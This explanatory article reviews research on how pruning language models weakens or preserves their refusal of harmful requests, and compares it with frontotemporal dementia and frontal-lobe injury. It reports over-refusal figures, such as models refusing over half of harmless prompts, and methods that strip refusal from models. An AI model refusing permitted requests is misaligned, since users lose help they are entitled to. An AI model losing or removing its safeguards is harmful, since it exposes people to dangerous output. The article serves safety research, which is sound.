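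Removing only a few layers was enough to eliminate some abilities. Qwen had lost both abilities once four of its 28 layers were removed. With one layer removed, Llama kept 0.35 of its mathematics ability and at least 0.75 of every other ability. Removing a second layer reduced its function calling to zero.

### Two conclusions from one experiment

Because chance alone earns a safety score of 0.5, the uncorrected figures make refusal look sturdier than it was. OLMo scored 0.85 before pruning and kept 0.85 of that, so its new score was 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The corrected retention is therefore

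(0.7225 − 0.5) / (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.64

The safety score depends only on the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts, and the corrected retention is the share of that gap that remains. OLMo's gap shrank from 70 percentage points to about 45.

A gap can shrink because a model refuses fewer unsafe prompts or because it refuses more harmless ones, so the refusal rate on unsafe prompts also matters. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

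These results support both the claim that capabilities failed first and the claim that refusal was badly hurt. The models kept a larger share of their refusals than of their mathematics or function calling. Even if the model that started at a 97% refusal rate was the one that ended at 29%, it kept 0.30 of its refusals, while no model kept more than 0.07 of either skill. But refusal still fell far below its starting level, and models that used to refuse most unsafe prompts now refused about half of them at best.

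We can't tell from either comparison whether the pruned models were dangerous, because Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers that weren't refusals were harmful.

Whether restraint fails before knowledge varies between models. SmolLM2 kept 0.68 of its knowledge score but only 0.29 of its safety score, so its restraint failed first. Llama and OLMo lost knowledge first, but their knowledge results are weak evidence because they scored only 7 and 11 points above chance before pruning.

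### Whether the four models agree

Dhoka and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's *W* to measure whether the models lost their abilities in the same order. For each model, the six abilities are ranked from 1 (most damaged) to 6 (least damaged), and each ability's four ranks are added up. If the models agree perfectly, the totals are 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. If they have nothing in common, every total should be close to the average, 14. *W* compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

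*W* = sum of (total − 14)² / 280

With corrected scores, the rank totals are 6.5 for function calling, 8.5 for mathematics, 13 for structured output, 15 for knowledge, 20 for safety and 21 for instruction following. Their squared differences from the mean of 14 add up to 173.5. Perfect agreement would give 280, so *W* is 173.5 / 280, or 0.62. Four random rankings would give a *W* of 0.25 on average.

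Without the correction for guessing, *W* is 0.92, which suggests near-perfect agreement. It is that high partly because credit for guessing helps knowledge and safety rank as the two least damaged abilities in every model. The corrected *W* is the better measure of agreement. With the correction, safety still ranks among the three least damaged abilities in all four models.

### Broken text among the non-refusals

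Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) separately repeated the test on one of the same models in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They removed layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, discarded answers as broken if they repeated themselves too much, and had a safety classifier judge the rest.

| Model | Layers removed | Mathematics kept | Refusal gap kept | Answers to harmful prompts that passed the filter |
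|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 of 28 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 of 28 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 of 28 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 28 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 35% |

Mathematics fell further than refusal in every row. The difference is too large to attribute to chance in every row except Qwen3 with one layer removed. Harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 never rose above 1.1%. In Qwen3 it reached 27% with four layers removed, but that figure is based on 37 readable answers from a model that could solve only 6% of the mathematics problems.

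Dhoka and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused less often after they removed seven of its layers, but many of its non-refusals were probably broken text that could not have helped anyone do harm. When Azizi and colleagues pruned the same model, only 23% of its answers to harmful prompts were readable after they removed six layers, and 1% after eight, though the two teams may have removed different layers.

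### Skill can return without refusal

Healing, which means retraining a model after removing layers, is training rather than damage. But people usually do it before they use the model, so the healed model is the one that matters in practice.

Dhoka and colleagues had each unpruned model answer six sets of prompts, one of which dealt with safety, and trained the pruned model on the good answers. With a million tokens divided evenly among the sets, the models regained between 0.54 and 0.97 of their original function calling, but only 0.15 to 0.38 of their mathematics. Their safety scores returned to between 0.96 and 1.04 of the original. Training on 4.48 million tokens raised mathematics to between 0.29 and 0.58. That is still very little training, since *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods that partly restore a pruned model's ability to write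 out answers typically need billions of tokens.

Refusal came back quickly because the training data included refusals. In another version of the experiment, a planning program used short trial runs to set how much of each dataset to use, and for Qwen it used none of the safety data. The healed model regained 58% of its function calling and 77% of its structured output. It refused 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% before pruning, and 6% of harmless ones, down from 51%.

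The safety score barely reflects this change. It was 0.73 before pruning and 0.72 after healing, a retention of 0.99, because the gap between the two refusal rates hardly moved. The healed Qwen distinguished unsafe prompts from harmless ones about as well as before, but it refused only about half as many of the unsafe ones.

The original Qwen was too cautious, and healing with equal amounts of data from each set brought back its habit of refusing more than half of harmless prompts. A third version used more data for the abilities that had suffered most but still included some for safety. It refused 9% of harmless prompts and, judging by its safety score, about 68% of unsafe ones.

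These results come from very small models and a single way of choosing layers. The refusal counts depend on a detector that looks for 27 phrases in the first 300 characters of an answer. It agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample of 240 answers and missed about one refusal in eight.

### Larger models

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight of its 32 layers removed using the method of Men and colleagues. The model's score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 70.4% to 2.1%. Its refusal figures can't be trusted. The share of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests rose from 3.8% to 70.4%, but the model also appeared to refuse 76.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.4%. A model is unlikely to become so much more willing to answer harmful requests while also refusing so many more harmless ones. On another set of harmful requests, 98% of its answers got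 stuck repeating themselves, so the automatic judge was probably labelling nonsense as "unsafe" or "refusal".

von Rad and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost half its layers and then gone through long retraining. It scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 61.4%. Its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 30.0%, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87% to 36%. Refusal and mathematics therefore fell by about the same proportion, while knowledge survived.

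However, this model's refusals were more likely weakened by its retraining, or by the version of Llama it started from, than by the removal of layers. A sister model with the same starting point and retraining, made by narrowing the layers instead of removing them, refused just as rarely (36%) even though it kept much more of its mathematical ability. The retrained model may never have had any safety training.

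### Skipping and repeating layers

FlexiDepth is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that keeps all its layers, but a small trained component decides, for each word, which of the last sixteen to skip. Li and Harris found that it kept 93% of the original's GSM8K score but gave more unsafe answers. The rate rose from 3.8% to 12.0% on plain HarmBench requests, and from 9.0% to 55.4% when the requests were wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

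Most of the safety loss came from skipping layers while the model read the request. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers 41.7% of the time. When Li and Harris made it use every layer while reading but let it skip layers while writing the answer, the rate fell to 9.6%. When it could skip layers only while reading, the rate was 36.4%. Which layers it skipped also mattered. In a further test on WildJailbreak prompts, restoring only layer 18 during reading cut unsafe answers from 50% to 22%, while restoring only layer 32 did not change the rate.

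Azizi and colleagues' main experiment tested models that run the same layers several times. Operators can use fewer passes to save money. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally makes four passes. With two, it kept 89% of its GSM8K score and 78% of its refusal gap, and its harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Nearly all of its answers were still readable. With one pass, it kept 40% of its GSM8K score and 16% of its refusal gap. Refusal also seemed to fall further than mathematics in two related models run with one pass, but those differences could be due to chance.

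The model could still recognize harmful requests, but it lacked the later step that turns recognition into refusal. A simple classifier could tell whether a request was harmful from the activations after one pass almost as well as from those after four.

Azizi and colleagues suspected that this step was missing because safety training normally adjusts only the output of the final pass. They gave Ouro-1.4B further safety training on either the final pass or a pass chosen at random for each example, with three runs of each method. They then tested the models with a single pass. After training on the final pass, refusal fell further than mathematics in all three runs. After training on random passes, mathematics fell further than refusal in all three, but the difference was clear in only one. These models still refused about half of harmless prompts.

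## Deleting individual weights

A pruning program can set individual weights to zero throughout the network instead of removing whole layers. Most of the models researchers have tested refuse plain harmful requests about as often after a fifth of their weights are set to zero. Heavier pruning reduces refusals, but many of the answers given instead are broken text.

### Which weights to delete

The *sparsity* of a pruned model is the share of its weights that are zero, so pruning to 30% sparsity deletes three weights in ten. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It is also the most widely used, according to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026).

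A newer method called Wanda (for "weights and activations") also considers how large an input each weight usually receives. It runs the model on sample text and gives each weight a score:

score = size of the weight × typical size of its input

Among the weights that feed into the same output, it deletes those with the lowest scores. Suppose that four weights feed one output:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
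|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Typical input | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Wanda score | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes weights 3 and 4, while Wanda deletes weights 1 and 4. Wanda does less damage on ordinary text because it keeps weight 3, which contributes the most there. But like GPTQ, Wanda relies on ordinary sample text, so it may delete a weight that matters only for harmful requests.

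If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest 30% account for only 1.5% of the sum of the squared weights. Deleting them, which gives a sparsity of 30%, shifts the weights by √0.015, or about 0.12 of their length. Peng and colleagues measured random noise in the same unit. At 20% sparsity the shift is about 0.07, and at 50% it is about 0.27. Deleting 30% of the weights at random shifts them much further, by √0.3, or 0.55. In the noise experiments, Llama 2 no longer predicted text well once the shift exceeded about 0.4.

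In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal found that randomly deleting 30% of Mistral 7B's weights raised its perplexity from 4.4 to more than 41,000, while deleting 50% with the Wanda pruning method raised it only to 4.5.

They also found that deleting individual weights saved no storage and no time on an Apple computer. A zero takes up as much space as any other number unless the software or hardware can skip it. People have less reason to deploy models pruned this way than models with rounded weights, so the experiments matter more as evidence about how networks store restraint than as evidence about deployed models.

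### Three kinds of answer

Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA with Wanda at four levels and, separately, rounded its weights to 4 bits. They gave each version 420 harmful inputs and sorted the answers into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and harmful compliance. The table's last column is calculated from their figures and excludes the incoherent answers.

| Damage | Genuine refusal | Incoherent failure | Harmful compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
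|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit rounding | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

The model changed sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, mostly by becoming incoherent. Failures rose from 3.8% to 22.0%. Genuine refusals fell by 9.7 points, faster than at lower sparsity, but did not collapse suddenly. The model was not tested at 40%, so the exact point where it began to break is unknown.

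A plain refusal rate would be misleading here, because harmful compliance was lower at 50% sparsity than in the undamaged model. Compliance peaked at 30% sparsity, only 3.4 points above the undamaged model, which is a small rise for a test with 420 inputs.

Among the coherent answers, though, the share of refusals fell at every step, from 39% to 28%, so the three-way count is not evidence that restraint survived. Pruning weakened both the model's tendency to refuse and its ability to write coherently, and at 50% sparsity the second effect was larger.

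This experiment can't settle whether restraint or ability failed first. LLaVA complied with most of the harmful inputs before any damage, so it had little restraint to lose. Elluru and colleagues measured ordinary ability in a smaller version of LLaVA, where they compressed only the parts that handle images.

### Light pruning of six models

Li and colleagues tested lighter damage, magnitude pruning at 10% and 20% sparsity, on the six models that they had also rounded to 4 bits. They used the same 100 harmful requests and keyword detector. As in the rounding test, the number of refusals gained is the total number of changed outcomes minus the number of refusals lost.

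| Model | Lost at 10% | Gained at 10% | Net | Lost at 20% | Gained at 20% | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | +2 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | +3 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | +2 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

At 10% sparsity, no model refused less often overall. At 20%, three refused slightly less and three slightly more. Li and colleagues describe their pruning results as a collapse of the part of the network that supports safety, but they base this on the lost refusals alone. The largest net loss, in Qwen2.5-7B, comes from seven lost refusals and two gained. If each of those nine changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six.

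Pruning changed which requests a model refused. Removing 20% of the weights changed 24 of the 100 outcomes in the smallest Llama and 11 in the larger one. The experiment didn't test capability, so it shows only that restraint mostly survives damage this light.

### When pruning improved refusal

In an earlier experiment, *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that pruning could strengthen restraint. They put each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts and tried the resulting 2,250 requests on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights. They pruned only the attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it, using Wanda at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. These layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so 20% sparsity there deletes about 6% of the model.

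Llama 2 and Vicuna resisted the jailbreaks better as sparsity rose to 20%. Llama 2, which had the most safety training, improved most, and its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30% sparsity, it refused less often than it had originally. Mistral refused least often to begin with and did not improve.

Broken text can't explain the improvement, because Hasan and colleagues counted an irrelevant or inadequate answer as a successful jailbreak. Broken text might explain part of the decline at 30%. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 48.3% before pruning to 47.0% at 30% sparsity. Its score on the GSM8K word problems fell more, from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% sparsity and to 15.5% at 30%, a retention of 0.78.

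Their explanation is that light pruning makes a model less influenced by the story or false instructions that typically surround the harmful task in a jailbreak. In the pruned Llama 2, the words of the task were linked more strongly to each other and less to the surrounding text, and this effect also peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruned model also assigned higher perplexity to jailbreak prompts than the original did, which the researchers take as a sign that it had become more sensitive to unnatural wording.

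Two further tests add little evidence. With AdvBench requests in the same jailbreak prompts, Llama 2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded in four of ten attempts before pruning, none at 30% sparsity, and four or five at 10%, 20% and 40%, so the zero may be due to chance.

Later experiments limit the finding more than they confirm it. LLaVA refused less often at every level of Wanda pruning, and the gains in the edge-device study were no larger than the losses. Neither study tested the finding directly, since both pruned other models and mostly used plain harmful requests.

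Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, used jailbreak prompts to test pruned models, including Llama 2 7B. They deleted whole channels, which are groups of weights that share an input, and updated the selection as new prompts arrived. The pruned Llama 2 matched the unpruned model's decisions about what to refuse 70% of the time at a pruning ratio of 15%, and 62% of the time at 30%. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B were 89% and 82%. Protecting the channels that were most active on harmful prompts raised the figures at the 30% ratio to 74% for Llama 2 and 86% for Qwen2.5-14B.

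Deleting a channel does more concentrated damage than deleting scattered weights, so the two results for Llama 2 can both be right. Light pruning of attention layers may well help a thoroughly safety-trained model resist handwritten jailbreaks, but there is no good evidence that pruning strengthens restraint in general.

### Declining to stereotype

Rath and Maliakkal studied a different restraint, not guessing based on stereotypes. They used 12,148 questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question might mention a young person and an old one and ask which is forgetful. The model can choose the stereotyped answer, the other person, or "unknown", which is correct. Random guessing would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

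| Model, pruned with Wanda | Perplexity at 0%, 50% and 70% sparsity | Stereotyped answers at 0%, 50% and 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% |

Mistral at 50% sparsity is the clearest sign in these pruning experiments of a restraint failing first. Its perplexity barely changed, but it gave stereotyped answers more than half the time, well above the guessing rate, so it was not just answering at random. It sometimes gave the stereotyped answer on 41% of the questions where the intact model never did.

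Gemma and Phi, by contrast, lost capability first. At 50% sparsity, perplexity had risen by 47% in Gemma and 28% in Phi, but neither gave more stereotyped answers. At 70%, both gave such answers about as often as guessing would, and their perplexity had risen several-fold, which looks like general collapse.

Even the Mistral result has another possible explanation. Answering "unknown" takes reading skill as well as restraint, because the model has to notice that the text leaves something out. Pruning could have damaged that skill without much effect on perplexity, since fluent text seldom depends on it. Testing the same pruned model on reading comprehension would help to tell the two explanations apart.

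### Whether refusal has a place of its own

Wanda and magnitude pruning spread their damage across the network. If refusal depends on a small, separate set of weights, damage could in principle remove it and leave everything else intact, or the reverse. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) reports that about 3% of a model's weights matter disproportionately to refusal.

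Elluru and colleagues looked for where refusal arises in LLaVA by estimating, at each layer, the probability that the model would begin its answer with a refusal word. On harmful inputs, the probability was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. On harmless inputs, it stayed below 2.5% throughout. Refusal therefore develops gradually, from the middle of the network onwards.

They then divided the model into 81 components and ranked them by how strongly each one affected refusal. When they deleted half the weights in the top 30, the "safety-critical" ones, the model genuinely refused 32.5% of harmful inputs. When they did the same to 30 randomly chosen components, it refused 32.6% on average over ten trials. Pruning only the highest-ranked component, the projector that passes image information to the language model, left refusal at 35.8%, closer to the undamaged model's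 39.0% than any other set they tried.

If a few components were essential to refusal, the top 30 should have mattered more than a random 30. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a random 30 of the 81 components includes about 11 of the top 30 on average, and each component may have still functioned with the half of its weights that remained. The result is also compatible with the 3% figure, since each component is a large block of weights and a small set of important weights could be scattered across nearly all of them.

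Some proposed defences rely on a related assumption, that the directions in which safety training moves a model's weights carry safety and little else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main safety directions. Both the mathematics training and the harmful training were more effective when restricted to these directions than when restricted to random ones.

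Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the safety directions. The models became less harmful, but also worse at mathematics. They conclude that models learn easily along these directions whatever the task, and that safety is entangled with general ability.

Their method detects broad directions that involve many weights, so it would probably miss a scattered set of individually important weights. The evidence so far suggests that some weights matter much more to refusal than others, but nobody has found a self-contained part of the network used only for refusal.

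### Losing the ability to do harm

A model can also lose a harmful capability while keeping its restraint. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. They deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

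The table shows results under a jailbreak, with deletions that lower accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points. The harmfulness score is higher for specific, usable help, so gibberish scores close to zero. The refusal rate also includes answers that only give a warning.

| Model | Stage of training | Fall in harmfulness | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 48% | 19% | 25% |
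| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 92% | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 94% | 48% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 96% | 87% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 18% | 23% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 66% | 40% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 37% | 33% | 8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 46% | 96% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Finished | 99% | 87% | 99% |

Refusal rose in every chat model and fell in the base versions of Mistral and OLMo. The Qwen base model behaved more like a chat model, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data already contained refusals.

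A model that refuses more will score as less harmful even if it has lost no ability, so the researchers repeated the test on copies whose refusal they had disabled. Harmfulness still fell by 82% in the Llama chat model and 73% in the finished OLMo, and these models often produced repetitive nonsense instead of a harmful answer. It fell by only 39% in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, and by 12% in the Mistral chat model, which had no explicit safety training. In those two, most of the earlier drop in harmfulness came from extra refusals. Fairly thorough safety training seems to be needed before a model's ability to write harmful answers depends on weights that its other abilities don't need.

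The effect depends on which weights are deleted. Deleting the same number of similarly sized weights at random changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability, so an accident is very unlikely to produce this result. Harmfulness also can't be separated cleanly from every ability. Deleting the weights behind factual recall reduced both knowledge and harmfulness.

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues also found that deleting a different set of weights had the opposite effect, impairing refusal but leaving the ability to produce harmful answers intact. The two results form a double dissociation, in which either function can fail while the other survives. Neurologists treat this pattern as strong evidence that two functions rely at least partly on different machinery.

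The separation is imperfect. The pruned Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. It also refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%, probably because they resemble requests it had learned to refuse. The Qwen models usually answered these questions, but often apologised first.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to make existing models safer without retraining them. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that account for most of its performance. They deleted the weights most associated with unsafe answers, about 3% of the total, which is far more than Orgad and colleagues deleted.

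| Model | Unsafe answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Conversation score out of 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8%, 1.2% | 22.7%, 46.0% | 8.1, 7.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2%, 4.3% | 17.7%, 25.3% | 8.8, 7.7 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8%, 3.8% | 16.3%, 24.3% | 8.9, 8.1 |

How Si and colleagues removed the weights mattered as much as how many they removed. When they deleted 3% of Mistral 7B's weights evenly in a single pass, the model's conversation score fell to 2.7 and it still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time. The better results in the table came from a step-by-step search that checked the model's behaviour along the way.

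Mistral 7B became safer partly because it refused more requests in general, including nearly half of harmless ones. The larger models stopped giving most of their unsafe answers with a much smaller rise in refusals of harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in the Qwen2.5 family. They could not separate harmful answers from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion weights. They could at 7 billion, though this did considerable damage to the model, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

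## Frontotemporal dementia and injury to the frontal lobes

Neurologists have asked for well over a century which functions a damaged brain loses first. One old answer is that the newest and most complex functions go first, which would mean that restraint fails early. Some brain diseases and injuries fit this answer, but in Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, memory usually fails before restraint.

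### Jackson's idea of dissolution

The best-known version of this answer comes from the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884). Jackson took from the philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that the nervous system evolved by building new layers over old ones. He held that disease reverses this process, so that patients lose the newest and most complex functions first and the oldest and most automatic ones last. He called this reversal *dissolution*.

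*An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level represents the movements and sensations of the body's parts, and the two higher levels each represent them again. Each level also suppresses the ones below it, so damage to a high level causes both *negative symptoms*, which are lost functions, as in paralysis, and *positive symptoms*, which are lower-level activities that the damage has released. These activities are cruder and more general than the lost functions.

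*Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (Wiest, 2012) gives examples of behaviour that can appear after frontal lobe damage. A newborn baby grasps whatever touches its palm. This reflex disappears as the frontal cortex matures, but it can return in an adult whose frontal lobes are damaged, because the circuit for it is still there and the frontal cortex no longer inhibits it. A more elaborate example is *utilization behaviour*, in which a patient who sees an object picks it up and uses it without being asked, and continues after the examiner says to stop.

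If social restraint works the same way, a patient's obscene remark is a positive symptom, because the impulse was already present and the damage removed the restraint on it. The impulse is comparable to a base model's readiness to answer anything, which is present before safety training.

Jackson also separated local from uniform dissolution, a distinction that *John Hughlings Jackson* (2018) lists among the theory's four principles. Uniform dissolution affects the whole nervous system, as alcohol does, and Jackson expected the highest level to fail first. Local dissolution affects one part, and what the patient loses depends on which part it is. Frontotemporal dementia and frontal injuries are both local, so they can show that damage to a high level releases lower ones, but not that the high level is the most fragile.

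### A dementia that begins with behaviour

Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and in the temporal lobes, behind the temples. Its most common form, the *behavioural variant*, changes a person's conduct and personality. According to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, this variant typically appears before age 65, and the changes in behaviour often come before any significant cognitive decline.

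Doctors diagnose behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia with criteria that an international group published in 2011. A "possible" diagnosis requires at least three of six features and evidence that the patient is getting worse. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in everyday functioning and typical changes on a brain scan. A "definite" diagnosis requires a tissue examination or a known genetic mutation.

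In *Fourteen years later*, Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) counted the six features in 110 patients at a Sydney clinic who had a probable diagnosis.

| Feature | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | 89.1% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | 82.7% |
| Disinhibition | 80.9% |
| Overeating, changed diet or putting things in the mouth | 80.9% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | 53% |
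| Poor executive function, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 14.5% |

The last row matters most here. The textbook patient does badly on tests of executive function, which covers planning, switching between tasks and overriding habits, but still remembers recent events and can copy a drawing. Only 16 of the 110 patients matched this description. The others did not necessarily have poor memories, since a patient could also fail to match it by doing well on the executive tests or badly on the spatial ones. But Piguet and colleagues note that some patients have marked memory problems, which do not rule out the diagnosis, whereas *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* calls memory complaints unusual in this group of diseases.

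Timing may help to explain why so few patients fitted the textbook description. They had been ill for an average of 4.4 years when the clinic first assessed them, so others could have fitted it in the first year or two. Some may also have had a different disease, since eight of the 27 patients whose brains were examined after death had the changes typical of Alzheimer's disease. On the other hand, Piguet and colleagues left out anyone who scored below 50 out of 100 on a general cognitive test, which probably removed some of the patients with the worst memories. Those who remained averaged 77. In *GABA and glutamate deficits from frontotemporal lobar degeneration are associated with disinhibition*, Murley, Rouse and colleagues (2020) reported an average of 96 for healthy people of similar age on an earlier version of the test.

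A series of 48 patients from Kolkata gives better evidence of the order of failure. In *Using the Revised Diagnostic Criteria for Frontotemporal Dementia in India*, Ghosh, Dutt and colleagues (2013) used medical records to work out when each symptom had appeared. Among the 29 patients whose sequence was clear, disinhibition came first in 54% and was one of the first three symptoms in all. Of the full 48, 44 had shown early disinhibition. The most common kind was nudity, urination or defecation in public, followed by verbal or physical aggression. Utilization behaviour, a released behaviour in Jackson's sense, appeared in 77% of the patients.

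The Kolkata team tested memory and spatial skills in 58% of the patients and found them largely preserved, while everyone tested had poor executive function. This is closer to the textbook picture, and the patients had come to the clinic sooner, on average 2.9 years after the first symptoms. But most of the 48 patients already had moderate or severe dementia, and some were not tested because their dementia was too severe, so the finding of preserved memory applies only to those well enough to be tested. Families also supplied the history, and relatives are more likely to remember when a patient made a scene in public than when the patient became slightly forgetful.

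A more basic limitation of both series is that disinhibition is one of the features used to diagnose frontotemporal dementia, and spared memory is part of another. A person whose frontotemporal disease began with forgetfulness is therefore more likely to receive a different diagnosis and be left out of the count. The figures are good evidence that restraint can fail while memory is spared, but a poor guide to how often degeneration of the frontal and temporal lobes impairs restraint first.

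These patients also lose more than restraint. Apathy was the most common feature in Sydney, and 81% of the patients had it along with disinhibition, loss of empathy or both. Someone who makes crude remarks to strangers may also no longer start conversations, cook or pay bills. In Jackson's terms, the negative symptoms are at least as prominent as the positive ones.

### EVR and Phineas Gage

A surgical injury separates lost restraints from preserved capabilities more clearly than a spreading disease does, because the damage has a clear boundary and does not grow. The classic patient is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985). EVR was an accountant with a family and a good reputation. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, along with frontal tissue on both sides.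 Most of the lost tissue was in the *ventromedial* region, the lower and inner parts of the lobes.

His results on standard tests showed no apparent loss. His IQ was around 130, higher than about 98% of people's, and his memory was also well above average. He did well on a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule without warning and the patient has to notice and switch. Many people with frontal damage keep sorting by the old rule.

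But he put his savings into a business with a partner others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganized. His marriage ended, and he soon remarried against his family's advice and divorced again. He did so well on tests that some of his assessors thought he was malingering.

EVR's case shows that very high measured intelligence can coexist with badly impaired conduct. It is less clear that he lost restraint. The business venture and the hasty marriage look like failures to hold back, but he could also spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere without choosing one, which is nearly the opposite of impulsiveness. Saver and Damasio later gave him social problems and moral dilemmas to discuss, in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy* (1991). He could propose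 sensible solutions and foresee their consequences as well as healthy people can. He still knew how to behave and could explain it, but this knowledge did not guide what he did.

He also lost some capability, since he could no longer hold a job. An IQ test presents short, well-defined problems one at a time, with an examiner to keep things moving. As with damaged language models, whether ability seems to outlast restraint depends partly on which ability the examiner measures.

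The case of Phineas Gage is far more famous but much weaker evidence. Gage was a railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his head in 1848. *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?* (Magrath Guimet, Miller and colleagues, 2021) repeats the usual account, in which Gage's doctor, John Harlow, called him "fitful, irreverent" and said he had taken to swearing. Harlow published that description in 1868, eight years after Gage died. Gage never took a psychological test, because none existed. The historian Malcolm Macmillan, in *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000), showed how little first-hand evidence there is and how much later writers added to it. Gage also spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of self-control.

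### Beyond the frontal lobes

Jackson's scheme suggests a simple anatomy, in which lower parts of the brain produce impulses and the frontal lobes block them. Murley and colleagues found direct evidence that the frontal lobes contribute to this blocking, using a stop-signal task. People press a button to show which way an arrow points, but on some trials the arrow turns red just after it appears, and they have to hold back the press. The researchers compared the estimated stopping times of 20 healthy people and 33 patients. Some patients had behavioural variant disease and others had *progressive supranuclear palsy*, a related disorder that affects movement and often the frontal lobes.

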